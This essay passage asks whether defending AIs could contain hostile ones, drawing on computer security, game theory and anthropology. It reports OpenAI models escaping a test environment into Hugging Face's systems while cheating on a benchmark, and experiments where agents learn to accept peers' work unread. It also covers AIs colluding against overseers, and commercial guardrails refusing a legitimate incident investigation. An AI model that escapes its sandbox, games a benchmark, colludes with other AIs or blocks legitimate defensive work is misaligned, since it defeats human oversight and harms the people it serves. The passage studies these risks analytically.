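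A more fundamental criticism is that better defensive tools need not make the world safer. The Course Correct, a blog, calls the belief that they will "naive defensive acceleration" and argues that there is no single offence-defence balance to shift. In its example of three imaginary countries, each balance is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, so a figure below 1 favours attack. Countryland would have to spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace would to defend itself, while Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland needs for defence. Multiplying the two balances gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, which means that both countries have a reason to prefer attack.

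Countryland then builds impenetrable walls, and the second balance rises from 1/6 to 1. The product is now 3, so both countries are better off defending. But a third country, Stateground, has contagious weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. If the balance between Stateground and Countryland falls to 1/50 as a result, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1/4, and the whole system favours attack more than before. According to the blog, nobody knows the right way to combine such figures.

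This example concerns attackers who fear their own weapons, but a rogue AI might not fear its own. The main problem with a rogue AI is that it can choose which domain to attack. If people harden nine out of ten vulnerable domains, they save lives when the attacker is a criminal who knows only one method, but an AI that knows all ten methods can attack the domain that is still open.

Better defences can also protect a hostile AI. If one already controls a data centre, people have to attack it, and software that nobody can break into would make this harder. The Course Correct makes the same point about countries, where strong defences at home don't help to neutralise an enemy with even stronger defences. LeCun's specialist would therefore have the best chance in a world where attack is easy, which would also be the most dangerous world for everybody else.

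A partial shift towards defence might make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because peace then requires many weapons and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. A short war with an AI could still end in extinction, but the model gives a reason to doubt that every step towards defence is an improvement.

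None of these objections shows that hardening is pointless. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* sensibly argues that people should keep pushing the balance towards defence whichever side it now favours. The Course Correct also supports careful work on defence, but mainly calls for more attention to alliances and to institutions that can investigate and stop threats. The case for hardening is strongest where people can test it in advance and would never need to attack through it, as with protection against disease. Hardening does much less against an AI that has already taken control of computers and is still growing, and stopping such an AI may require some kind of defending AI.

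### Bargains between AIs

A friendly AI that can't win might still get something for people by making a deal. Stuart Armstrong considers this in *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs*. An indifferent AI has a goal unrelated to people, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would destroy people as a side effect. If many indifferent AIs negotiated with one friendly AI, they might divide the universe between their goals and leave the friendly AI a small part, perhaps the resources of a single galaxy. People could live extremely happy and meaningful lives there, and the indifferent AIs would object only to losing the resources.

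On this view, premise 5 requires too much, because the friendly AI needs only enough strength to make a deal worthwhile for the others. Bengio's condition for such deals is that neither side can be sure enough of defeating the other. For example, suppose a hostile AI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. On average it would end up with 72% of current resources (0.9 × 0.8), and the friendly AI with 8%. Both would therefore prefer an agreement that gave the friendly AI anything between 8% and 28%. If the hostile AI were 99.9% sure of winning a war that destroyed only 1%, it would offer no more than about 1.1%. That share could still be a galaxy or more if the AIs were dividing the universe, but on Earth it might not be enough to keep people alive.

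The agreement also has to last. A hostile AI whose resources grow faster than the friendly side's may accept a fair division now because it expects to be strong enough to break the agreement later. The friendly AI would need a way to monitor the hostile AI's growth, or a weapon that would still work after the balance of resources had changed. Both are harder to achieve if the hostile AI can build things in secret.

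Armstrong is more worried about what he calls false-friendly AIs, which have a distorted version of human values. One that wanted to keep people safe might shut them in bunkers, lobotomised and on medical drips. It would think the happy people in the friendly AI's galaxy were in danger, so it would object to their way of life as well as to the lost resources. The two AIs might settle on something dreadful, such as half-lobotomised humans. An AI that would treat people well if left alone could accept this as the best deal available.

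A reader of the post hoped that many false-friendly AIs would balance one another, with one protecting people's safety, another their freedom and a third their enjoyment. The reply was that the AIs might agree to keep people lobotomised in bunkers while a tiny part of each brain repeatedly made the same choices, which would technically count as freedom. An AI can satisfy the wording of each value and still leave out most of what people care about.

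A false-friendly AI would be built by accident, in a failed attempt to build a friendly one, and the closer the attempt came to success, the more dangerous the failure could be. Armstrong therefore advises designers to get a friendly AI exactly right, but also to make sure that if they fail, somebody else's friendly AI could safely compromise with the result. For instance, a false-friendly AI whose goals could be met by ruling one galaxy might leave the people in another galaxy alone.

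## What computer security shows about AI defence against AI attack

Computer security is the one field where AI attackers and AI defenders already compete, so it tests premise 5 (that a defending AI will be strong enough to win) in practice. AI has become very good at finding mistakes in software that let attackers in. Both sides can use this ability, but defenders have more work to do after finding a mistake.

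### Finding, patching and installing

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private files. To remove one, somebody has to find it, the program's maintainers have to write a patch (a correction to the code), and everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. An attacker also has to find the vulnerability and work out how to exploit it, but can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

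Researchers who find a vulnerability usually report it privately. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they customarily wait 90 days before publishing the details, or, if the maintainers finish a patch sooner, until about 45 days after the patch comes out. This gives users time to update.

The custom works only if attackers are slow. Suppose a defender finds a vulnerability on day 0, the maintainers finish a patch on day 14, and the last users install it on day 44. Attackers who discover the same vulnerability on day 60 are too late. If AI helps them discover it on day 20, they have 24 days to attack the remaining users. The maintainers could also use AI and finish the patch in 2 days instead of 14, but if the last users still took 30 days to install it, they would be exposed until day 32, and the attackers would have 12 days.

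Installing patches is hard to speed up because many separate organisations have to do it. A hospital has to check that a patch won't break its other equipment, and may have to switch machines off during the update. AI can help with the checking, but someone at the hospital still has to decide when to take the risk.

Patching in haste can also do damage. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's services and several US government agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that officials put most of them down to technical problems rather than attacks. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching, at a time when organisations were hurrying to fix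 vulnerabilities that AI had found. If an agency as expert as the NSA can disable its own systems this way, a small water company has good reason to be careful. A defending AI that installed patches everywhere at once would remove the delay, but a single bad patch could then cause failures everywhere.

### What defenders have found and fixed

The clearest measurements come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest in which teams built AI systems to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 vulnerabilities in real open-source software so that they could measure what share the systems found. CyberScoop reports that the seven teams' systems found 77% of them and patched 61%, taking 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs, but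 none of the six in C programs.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and patch software vulnerabilities, and made the systems available to everyone, according to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Each successful task, such as demonstrating or patching a vulnerability, cost about $152, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. At that price, even a poorly funded project could afford a search. But an attacker may need only one vulnerability, and 27 of the 70 planted for the contest were still unpatched at the end.

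In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave access first, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain important software, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

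Within a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. That was over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model, which suggests the older model had missed most of them. An attacker with a better model than the defender's could therefore still find many vulnerabilities to exploit in software that AI had already searched.

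Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figures for May 2026 show that the later steps were slower.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by outside security firms or, in a few cases, Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
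| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 vulnerabilities reported to them, some of which they had asked to receive before anyone assessed them. Anthropic says the number is low because many reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and the maintainers were overloaded. They were already dealing with many worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious vulnerability took two weeks to patch on average, compared with 45 minutes for the systems in DARPA's contest.

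This difference seems to have more to do with people than with AI. Companies that used a Claude model to check their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They could change the code themselves, while an open-source project often depends on a few volunteers who have to understand each report and make sure the patch is right. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model, but outside firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic had little reason to publicise how few of the vulnerabilities it reported had been fixed.

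Patching later became faster. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities. This is good news for defenders, though each patch still had to be installed on the computers that needed it.

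In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get early access. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in computer security. It planned to release the model widely but to limit its strongest security abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

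But the organisations that most needed help did not get early access. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services had only months to prepare for a swarm of AI attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Microsoft's early access helps a hospital that uses Microsoft's software and installs the updates, but it doesn't protect old equipment whose maker no longer supplies updates.

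### Proofs instead of patches

A defender who patches vulnerabilities one by one never knows how many are left. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can show that a program has no vulnerabilities of a certain kind. The programmer states a property, such as that the program never reads memory it shouldn't, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the property holds for every possible input. Another program then checks each step of the proof. The proof would protect people even against an AI much more intelligent than whoever wrote it, because there would be no vulnerability of that kind to find.

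Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs that would have made the property false.

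People also don't need to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checking program rejects any faulty step. This makes proofs one of the few defences that avoid the circularity objection to premise 3. A deceptive AI could still prove the wrong property, so people have to read the statement it proved, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

A proof covers only what it states, however. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and for programs that do one thing at a time. The software that a proved program relies on may also be faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a program that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. The test revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs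 to run. Proofs about programs also don't prevent employees from being tricked into giving away passwords.

### A weakness in the mathematics

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and shows who sent them, and it protects almost everything people do online. The weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics itself, so no ordinary patch could fix them.

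An earlier sign of this ability came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, so the company could publish both. In December the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

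They told the US government before the public. The remedy is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

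This is a good example of using a lead for defence without having to fight another AI or break into its computers. If the companies had been less careful, or if criminals had made the discovery first, the public might have learned of the weaknesses from an attack. But rivals can learn even from a limited warning that there is something to find. The companies justify the work partly by arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they note that there are laboratories outside America. Two laboratories made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that neither could have relied on being the only one for long.

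Time is again the main difficulty. Even the two companies that knew first may need until the end of June 2027 to replace the old cryptography, almost seven months after their statement, and other organisations will presumably take longer. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at computer attacks, and the companies made their discoveries some time before December. If open models reach the same ability on that schedule, many organisations will still be using the old cryptography when they do. And if the weaknesses affect encryption, changing to a new standard won't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

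### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Attackers were also using AI while defenders were patching. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software made for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organisations that neglected basic security had less room for error.

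This fits with Martin's report three weeks earlier that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation matching the number of new discoveries. The attackers apparently didn't need Mythos's discoveries, because so many organisations were still open to well-known attacks. The NCSC's evidence therefore shows that a defender who is better at finding vulnerabilities can still lose to an attacker who targets people the defender hasn't reached. It is weak evidence on whether a defending AI can find vulnerabilities better than an attacking one.

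On 5 December the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The FBI said that attackers had used AI since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. "Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary present-day AI. Skinner explains that the bureau uses the phrase because of an executive order. She also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

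Neither agency says how many attacks there were. *Double Trouble* (2026), published by Nippon.com, reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but it isn't clear from the count how many, and a fault in one widely used product could also cause a sudden jump.

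A different danger is that attackers can hijack an AI tool. In the largest theft of the period, in late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance, and that this was the only new part of a theft whose other steps needed no AI.

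A company that gives an AI access to its systems also gives that access to anyone who takes control of the AI. A defending AI would be an even better target, because it would need access to nearly everything it protected. Premise 5 therefore depends both on how effectively a defender fights hostile AI and on whether it can resist being turned against its owners. An organisation can reduce the risk by requiring a person's approval for some of the AI's actions, but each such requirement slows the defence.

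Government agencies have continued to raise their estimates of the threat. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of an annual review published in the autumn, predicted that AI would increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but probably would not change their goals. By December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If attackers' goals do stay the same, most will still want money or secrets, and a defender can discourage them by making theft expensive. That would not work against a rogue AI whose goal was to survive or spread.

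### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an AI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face used other AIs to defend itself, which made the attack the most direct test of premise 5 so far. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system broke into part of its network and spread through several groups of computers over a weekend. The system obtained several credentials, which work like passwords, and a limited set of internal data. The company found no sign that the system had tampered with the public models.

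Hugging Face discovered the attack with the help of AI that sorts real warnings from the daily noise of a large network. It then had AI agents examine a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents worked out what had happened, which credentials the attacker had touched and which actions were decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company shut the attacker out, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and fixed the vulnerability that had let the attacker in.

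Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the models' safety guardrails blocked because it looked like hacking. The guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers.

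At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that the company had probably caught the attack before the humans who started it became involved (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing. They had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark (Axios, 2026, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). No human had intended an attack, and after the announcement Delangue said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. OpenAI conceded in a later report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

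The incident is encouraging for premise 5 because the defending AI was probably the weaker one. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at computer attacks, but it was good enough to trace what OpenAI's models had done. Hugging Face also owned the computers, had a record of what had happened on them, and could disconnect and rebuild them at any time. A defender with that much control over the computers under attack may not need the stronger AI.

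But the defence began only after the attacker had spent a weekend inside, and Hugging Face could not take back whatever the attacker had already seen. The attacker was also a fairly easy opponent in one respect, because it was pursuing a high score on a test and had no obvious reason to hide copies of itself or come back after Hugging Face removed it. A rogue AI trying to survive would have had reason to do both, and might have used the same weekend to reach computers that Hugging Face couldn't rebuild.

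The mistake about the attacker's origin shows a risk of letting defenders strike back. The attack looked like the work of criminals or a hostile state, and a defending AI ordered to disable the source would have had to choose a target on that evidence. It might have attacked an American laboratory that had caused the damage by accident, or an innocent company whose computers the agents had used along the way.

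### Whether open weights help defenders more

Hugging Face's trouble with guardrails became part of a political dispute. On 24 July 2026, eight days after the company's disclosure, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other firms published an open letter supporting open-weight models. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI, whose models are mostly closed, but Anthropic did not sign.

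Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about competition and cost, but it also argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to them. The signatories argue that open models let many teams search for vulnerabilities, while a few closed models would each be a single point of failure that outsiders can't inspect. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace.

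Dario Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. People can remove the guardrails from an open model, nobody can monitor how others use it, and its developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

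Axios points out that both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run on them, and Anthropic sells access to models that only it can supply. Delangue's business depends on open models, which may be why he drew a stronger lesson from the attack than his company had. He told Forlini that open source was the fastest way to give defenders the abilities attackers already have. Hugging Face's disclosure only advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

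David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further than either, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. This overlooks the difference in ability between them, because a guardrail on the strongest closed model still matters if the open models can't yet do the same damage. In June the administration had itself used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had got round the guardrails on one of them.

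The Hugging Face incident shows that a defender can lose valuable time when a model refuses to help, though Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused. AI companies could reduce this problem by checking users in advance and relaxing the guardrails for those they trust. Anthropic had started such a scheme by May 2026 for security professionals who do legitimate work. But approval in advance is easier for a large company than for a small one that doesn't consider the problem until it is under attack. Approved users also have to send secret data to someone else's computers, which Hugging Face avoided by running GLM-5.2 itself.

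By contrast, the NCSC's report lists cheap open models as one reason attacks have become cheaper. It also lists illegally resold access to commercial models, so there would still be AI-assisted attacks without open models, though probably fewer. Neither piece of evidence shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

Whether a powerful new model helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on when each side gets it. If everyone gets it on the same day, both sides can start searching for vulnerabilities at once, but defenders also have to patch what they find and persuade people to install the patches, so attackers have the advantage for a while. If defenders get it six months earlier, they can fix many of the vulnerabilities before attackers start, and wide access afterwards helps smaller organisations check their own systems. Scott Alexander estimates that open models lag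 closed ones by about six months, which already gives defenders this head start as long as the closed laboratories use the time to help them. There would be no such lag if an open model led the field.

### People cannot be patched

These results come from computer security, where defenders have unusual advantages. Once somebody has corrected a program, anyone can copy the correction at almost no cost, and it works the same way on every computer that runs the same version. Engineers can test it on a spare machine, and if it fails they can usually restore the old version from a backup. Defenders have none of these advantages when protecting the human body. A vaccine has to go through trials on volunteers, factories have to make every dose, and someone has to give it to each person.

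Amodei chose biology as his example of a field where wide access to AI might help attackers much more than defenders. He fears that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute vaccines against COVID-19. Early access to a model let Mozilla fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. For a biological threat, six months of early access might be enough to design a vaccine, but probably not to make it and protect most of the world's people.

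People who defend computers can also lose sometimes and recover. Binance lost billions of dollars and Hugging Face lost control of part of its network for a weekend, but both survived and could learn from their mistakes. Computer security has improved largely through this kind of learning, which would not help against a first attack that killed most people.

Secure computers would still make some physical attacks harder. A rogue AI that wanted to make a pathogen might have to break into a laboratory, steal money to pay for materials or take over a factory's machines, and secure software could stop it at each of those points. This defence wouldn't stop someone who owns a laboratory and has downloaded an open model, because they don't need to break into anything.

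## Whether a majority of good AIs would contain the bad ones

Altman's 2015 argument relies on good AIs outnumbering bad ones, as good people outnumber bad people, rather than on one outstanding defender. Each good AI could be fairly ordinary, as GLM-5.2 was when it helped defend Hugging Face. Whether the argument carries over to AIs depends on why a majority of good people can restrain the bad ones.

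### Why numbers work among people

Thomas Hobbes gave the basic reason in the seventeenth century, when he wrote in *The Leviathan* that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this "approximate equality" in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help, because "even the strongest must sleep at times". Almost everyone therefore gains from rules against attacking one another. Some people will still break the rules, but Hart expected those who keep them willingly to be stronger than any likely combination of wrongdoers.

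In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of how people restrain one another in nomadic forager bands, which have no police and typically number a few dozen people. He believes that humans naturally tend to dominate one another, and that foragers stay equal only because the weak unite to dominate the strong. They usually begin with gossip and ridicule. The !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, may call a man who puts on airs "Big Chief". If ridicule fails, the band can ignore the man's orders, shun him, move away without him or expel him. As a last resort they kill him, and they often give the task to one of his relatives so that the family won't seek revenge.

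Weapons and language both help the weaker side. A Hadza hunter in Tanzania can kill a man he fears by ambushing him or attacking him while he sleeps, at little risk to himself. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* argues that clubs and stones created a balance of deterrence, in which nobody could get his way without gathering enough supporters. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, emphasizes language more. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of their own group, but only humans can agree on a victim and a plan in advance, which lets them strike before a bully can gather allies.

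The evidence for this is fairly thin. Boehm read scores of studies to find a few dozen usable reports, too few for statistics. He also mentions a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who killed repeatedly and whose frightened band simply treated him with great "respect". Wrangham concedes that nobody knows how often early humans executed bullies. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites foragers who were far from equal, including some on the Pacific Northwest coast who kept slaves.

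Later history is a bigger problem for Altman's comparison. According to Boehm, the main trend for more than five thousand years has been towards hierarchy, and some rulers have been far more despotic than any ape, even though their subjects greatly outnumbered them. Good majorities contain bullies reliably only when nobody is much stronger than the rest, everyone needs the others, people judge for themselves who has become dangerous, and they have time to form a coalition.

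### Strength and mutual need

Rough equality is harder to maintain among AIs than among people. An AI doesn't sleep, and one with copies in several data centres can survive a surprise attack on any one of them. Hart noted that some animals' shells make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. He wrote that if people had such protection, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.

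The number of AIs on each side is also a poor guide to their strength. A murderer confronted by a thousand people is still one person, but a hostile AI can copy itself onto any suitable computer it gets hold of. Each side's computing power matters more than its number of AIs, and computing power is very unevenly distributed. A single company may control more of it than a million people with one assistant each.

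Greater numbers can't always make up for a difference in ability. Four people acting together can probably overpower a man three times as strong as any of them, but a thousand beginners who vote on each move will still lose to a chess champion. If a hostile AI is dangerous because it has ideas that no other AI would think of, more AIs of ordinary ability may add little protection.

The leading laboratories' best models are now close in ability, so a coalition of several laboratories' AIs could probably overpower a rogue AI from any one of them. This rough equality might not last if one laboratory's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others.

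Hart expected that without rough equality, attempts to punish the strongest would fail and would be at least as dangerous as the wrongs they were meant to suppress. The weak would submit to a strong man on the best terms they could get, and several such men might then fight one another or keep an uneasy peace. His real-world example was international relations, where differences in strength between states had long made organised punishment impossible. With AI, people might similarly come to depend on whichever company or government had an AI strong enough to protect them.

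People could become the weak party. In *Of Justice*, Hume imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to resist them or make their resentment felt. He thought humans should treat such creatures gently but would not owe them justice, and that the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it. The relation would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other". *Hume on Resentment* takes him to mean that people owe justice only to those who can make their resentment felt.

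Hume mentioned how Europeans treated Native Americans, whom the colonists imagined to be creatures of this kind. Bengio uses the same history to warn about superhuman AI, which might see no need to bargain with people. A majority of good AIs could still protect people out of something like compassion. But people's own strength would no longer help keep the peace, as it does in a foraging band. People's safety would depend entirely on the AIs' goodwill, and so on premise 3, that people can build a trustworthy defender.

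Mutual need can restrain even the strong. Hume thought that people who could each meet all their own needs would have no use for justice. In the Arctic, according to Boehm, a person who lived alone was almost certain to die, so expulsion was a serious threat. Cloud companies and banks could do something similar to a hostile AI by refusing to rent it computers or handle its money. This would hurt an AI that has to pay its own costs, but not one whose owner has a private data centre. Expulsion can also fail when outcasts help each other. Boehm describes Arctic murderers and wife-stealers who survived by forming colonies with other outcasts, and hostile AIs could trade with one another in the same way.

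### Good owners and good AIs

Altman's argument assumes that AIs will be about as good as the people who use them. Bengio replies that an owner's goodwill may not be enough to make an AI behave morally, since harmful goals can arise without anyone intending them. If so, most AIs could be bad even if most of their owners are good.

AIs are also more likely than people to share the same faults. People have different parents, experiences and beliefs, so a weakness in one person is often absent in the next. But if a million people use the same model, they are all using copies of the same character. Bengio expects that only a few organisations will be able to afford to train the most advanced systems, so even a world with billions of AIs may contain only a handful of designs.

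If there are 100 AIs of equal strength, and each design has an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make its AIs join an attack, the number of designs matters far more than the number of AIs.

| How the 100 AIs are divided | Chance that most of them are flawed |
|---|---|
| 100 different designs | less than one in a trillion |
| Five designs with 20 copies each | 0.9% |
| One design with 60 copies, the other 40 mixed | 10% |
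| One design with 100 copies | 10% |

With five equally common designs, bad AIs are in the majority only if at least three of the designs are flawed. But if 60 of 100 AIs share one design, the other 40 can't outvote them, however varied they are. A popular product could therefore remove most of the protection that competition provides. Real designs also aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and much of the same text, so the true chance of a bad majority with five designs is probably between 0.9% and 10%.

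The commercial models whose guardrails blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the July attack had a milder version of this problem. They were not hostile, but a shared fault made them all useless at the same time.

### Agreements that leave people out

AIs with different faults might still cooperate against people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. People cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they cannot tell whether it will keep a promise. But the superintelligences might be able to check one another's code, and so make agreements that each knows the others will honour.

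He gave the example of an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to make staples. People ask another AI, which secretly wants to make paperclips, to check the designs. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve the design, even though the two AIs want different things and may never have exchanged a message.

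This is a serious objection to plans that rely on bad AIs to keep one another in check. It is weaker against Altman's version, in which most of the AIs are good, because an AI that cares about people would refuse the bargain or insist on including them. The example also requires the AIs to verify one another's commitments, which Yudkowsky said human-level intelligences cannot do. But Altman's version still requires people to know which AIs are good, and a checker that had secretly joined such a bargain would look much like an honest one.

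Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can prevent collusion among AI systems. He expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services rather than a few all-purpose agents. A secret agreement is hard to maintain among many systems with different knowledge and tasks, especially if they compete, have few chances to communicate and don't carry memories from one job to the next. A single system can ruin the plan by reporting it. If each of ten checkers has an independent 80% chance of joining, all ten join only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), but if they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80%.

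Some research on markets supports Drexler. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites findings that adding sellers tends to reduce price-fixing among language models, though not steadily, and that a single participant with a suitable strategy can break up collusion between pricing algorithms. However, models from the same family more often settle on the same choice when they cannot communicate.

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what people will build. The AI services Drexler describes do short, limited jobs, whereas companies in 2026 were selling agents that remember earlier work, use many tools and work together for days. Developers could give up some of those features for safety, but they would lose much of what customers pay for.

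### Collusion in experiments

Recent experiments show that present-day AIs can start colluding without any plan to harm people. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Shi and colleagues devised earlier that year. In each round, two AI agents complete separate tasks and then judge each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of how it was done. However, the logs are several times longer than the messages the agents can send, so they can follow the rule only by rejecting the work.

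After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the quality of the work. Most of the work is correct, so an agent that obeys the rule keeps hearing that it was wrong. It starts writing itself notes about being less strict, and eventually accepts work without the log. Across ten models, agents started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

The scoring favours accepting work unread over rejecting it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a good majority to contain bad AIs. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches the quality of the other agent's work. If that work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it unread earns 10*p* points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). At the experiment's 87% success rate, accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

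Luo and colleagues also worked out how heavily a designer would have to penalise the acceptance of bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs 1 plus a penalty λ. Accepting without the log stops paying only when

λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

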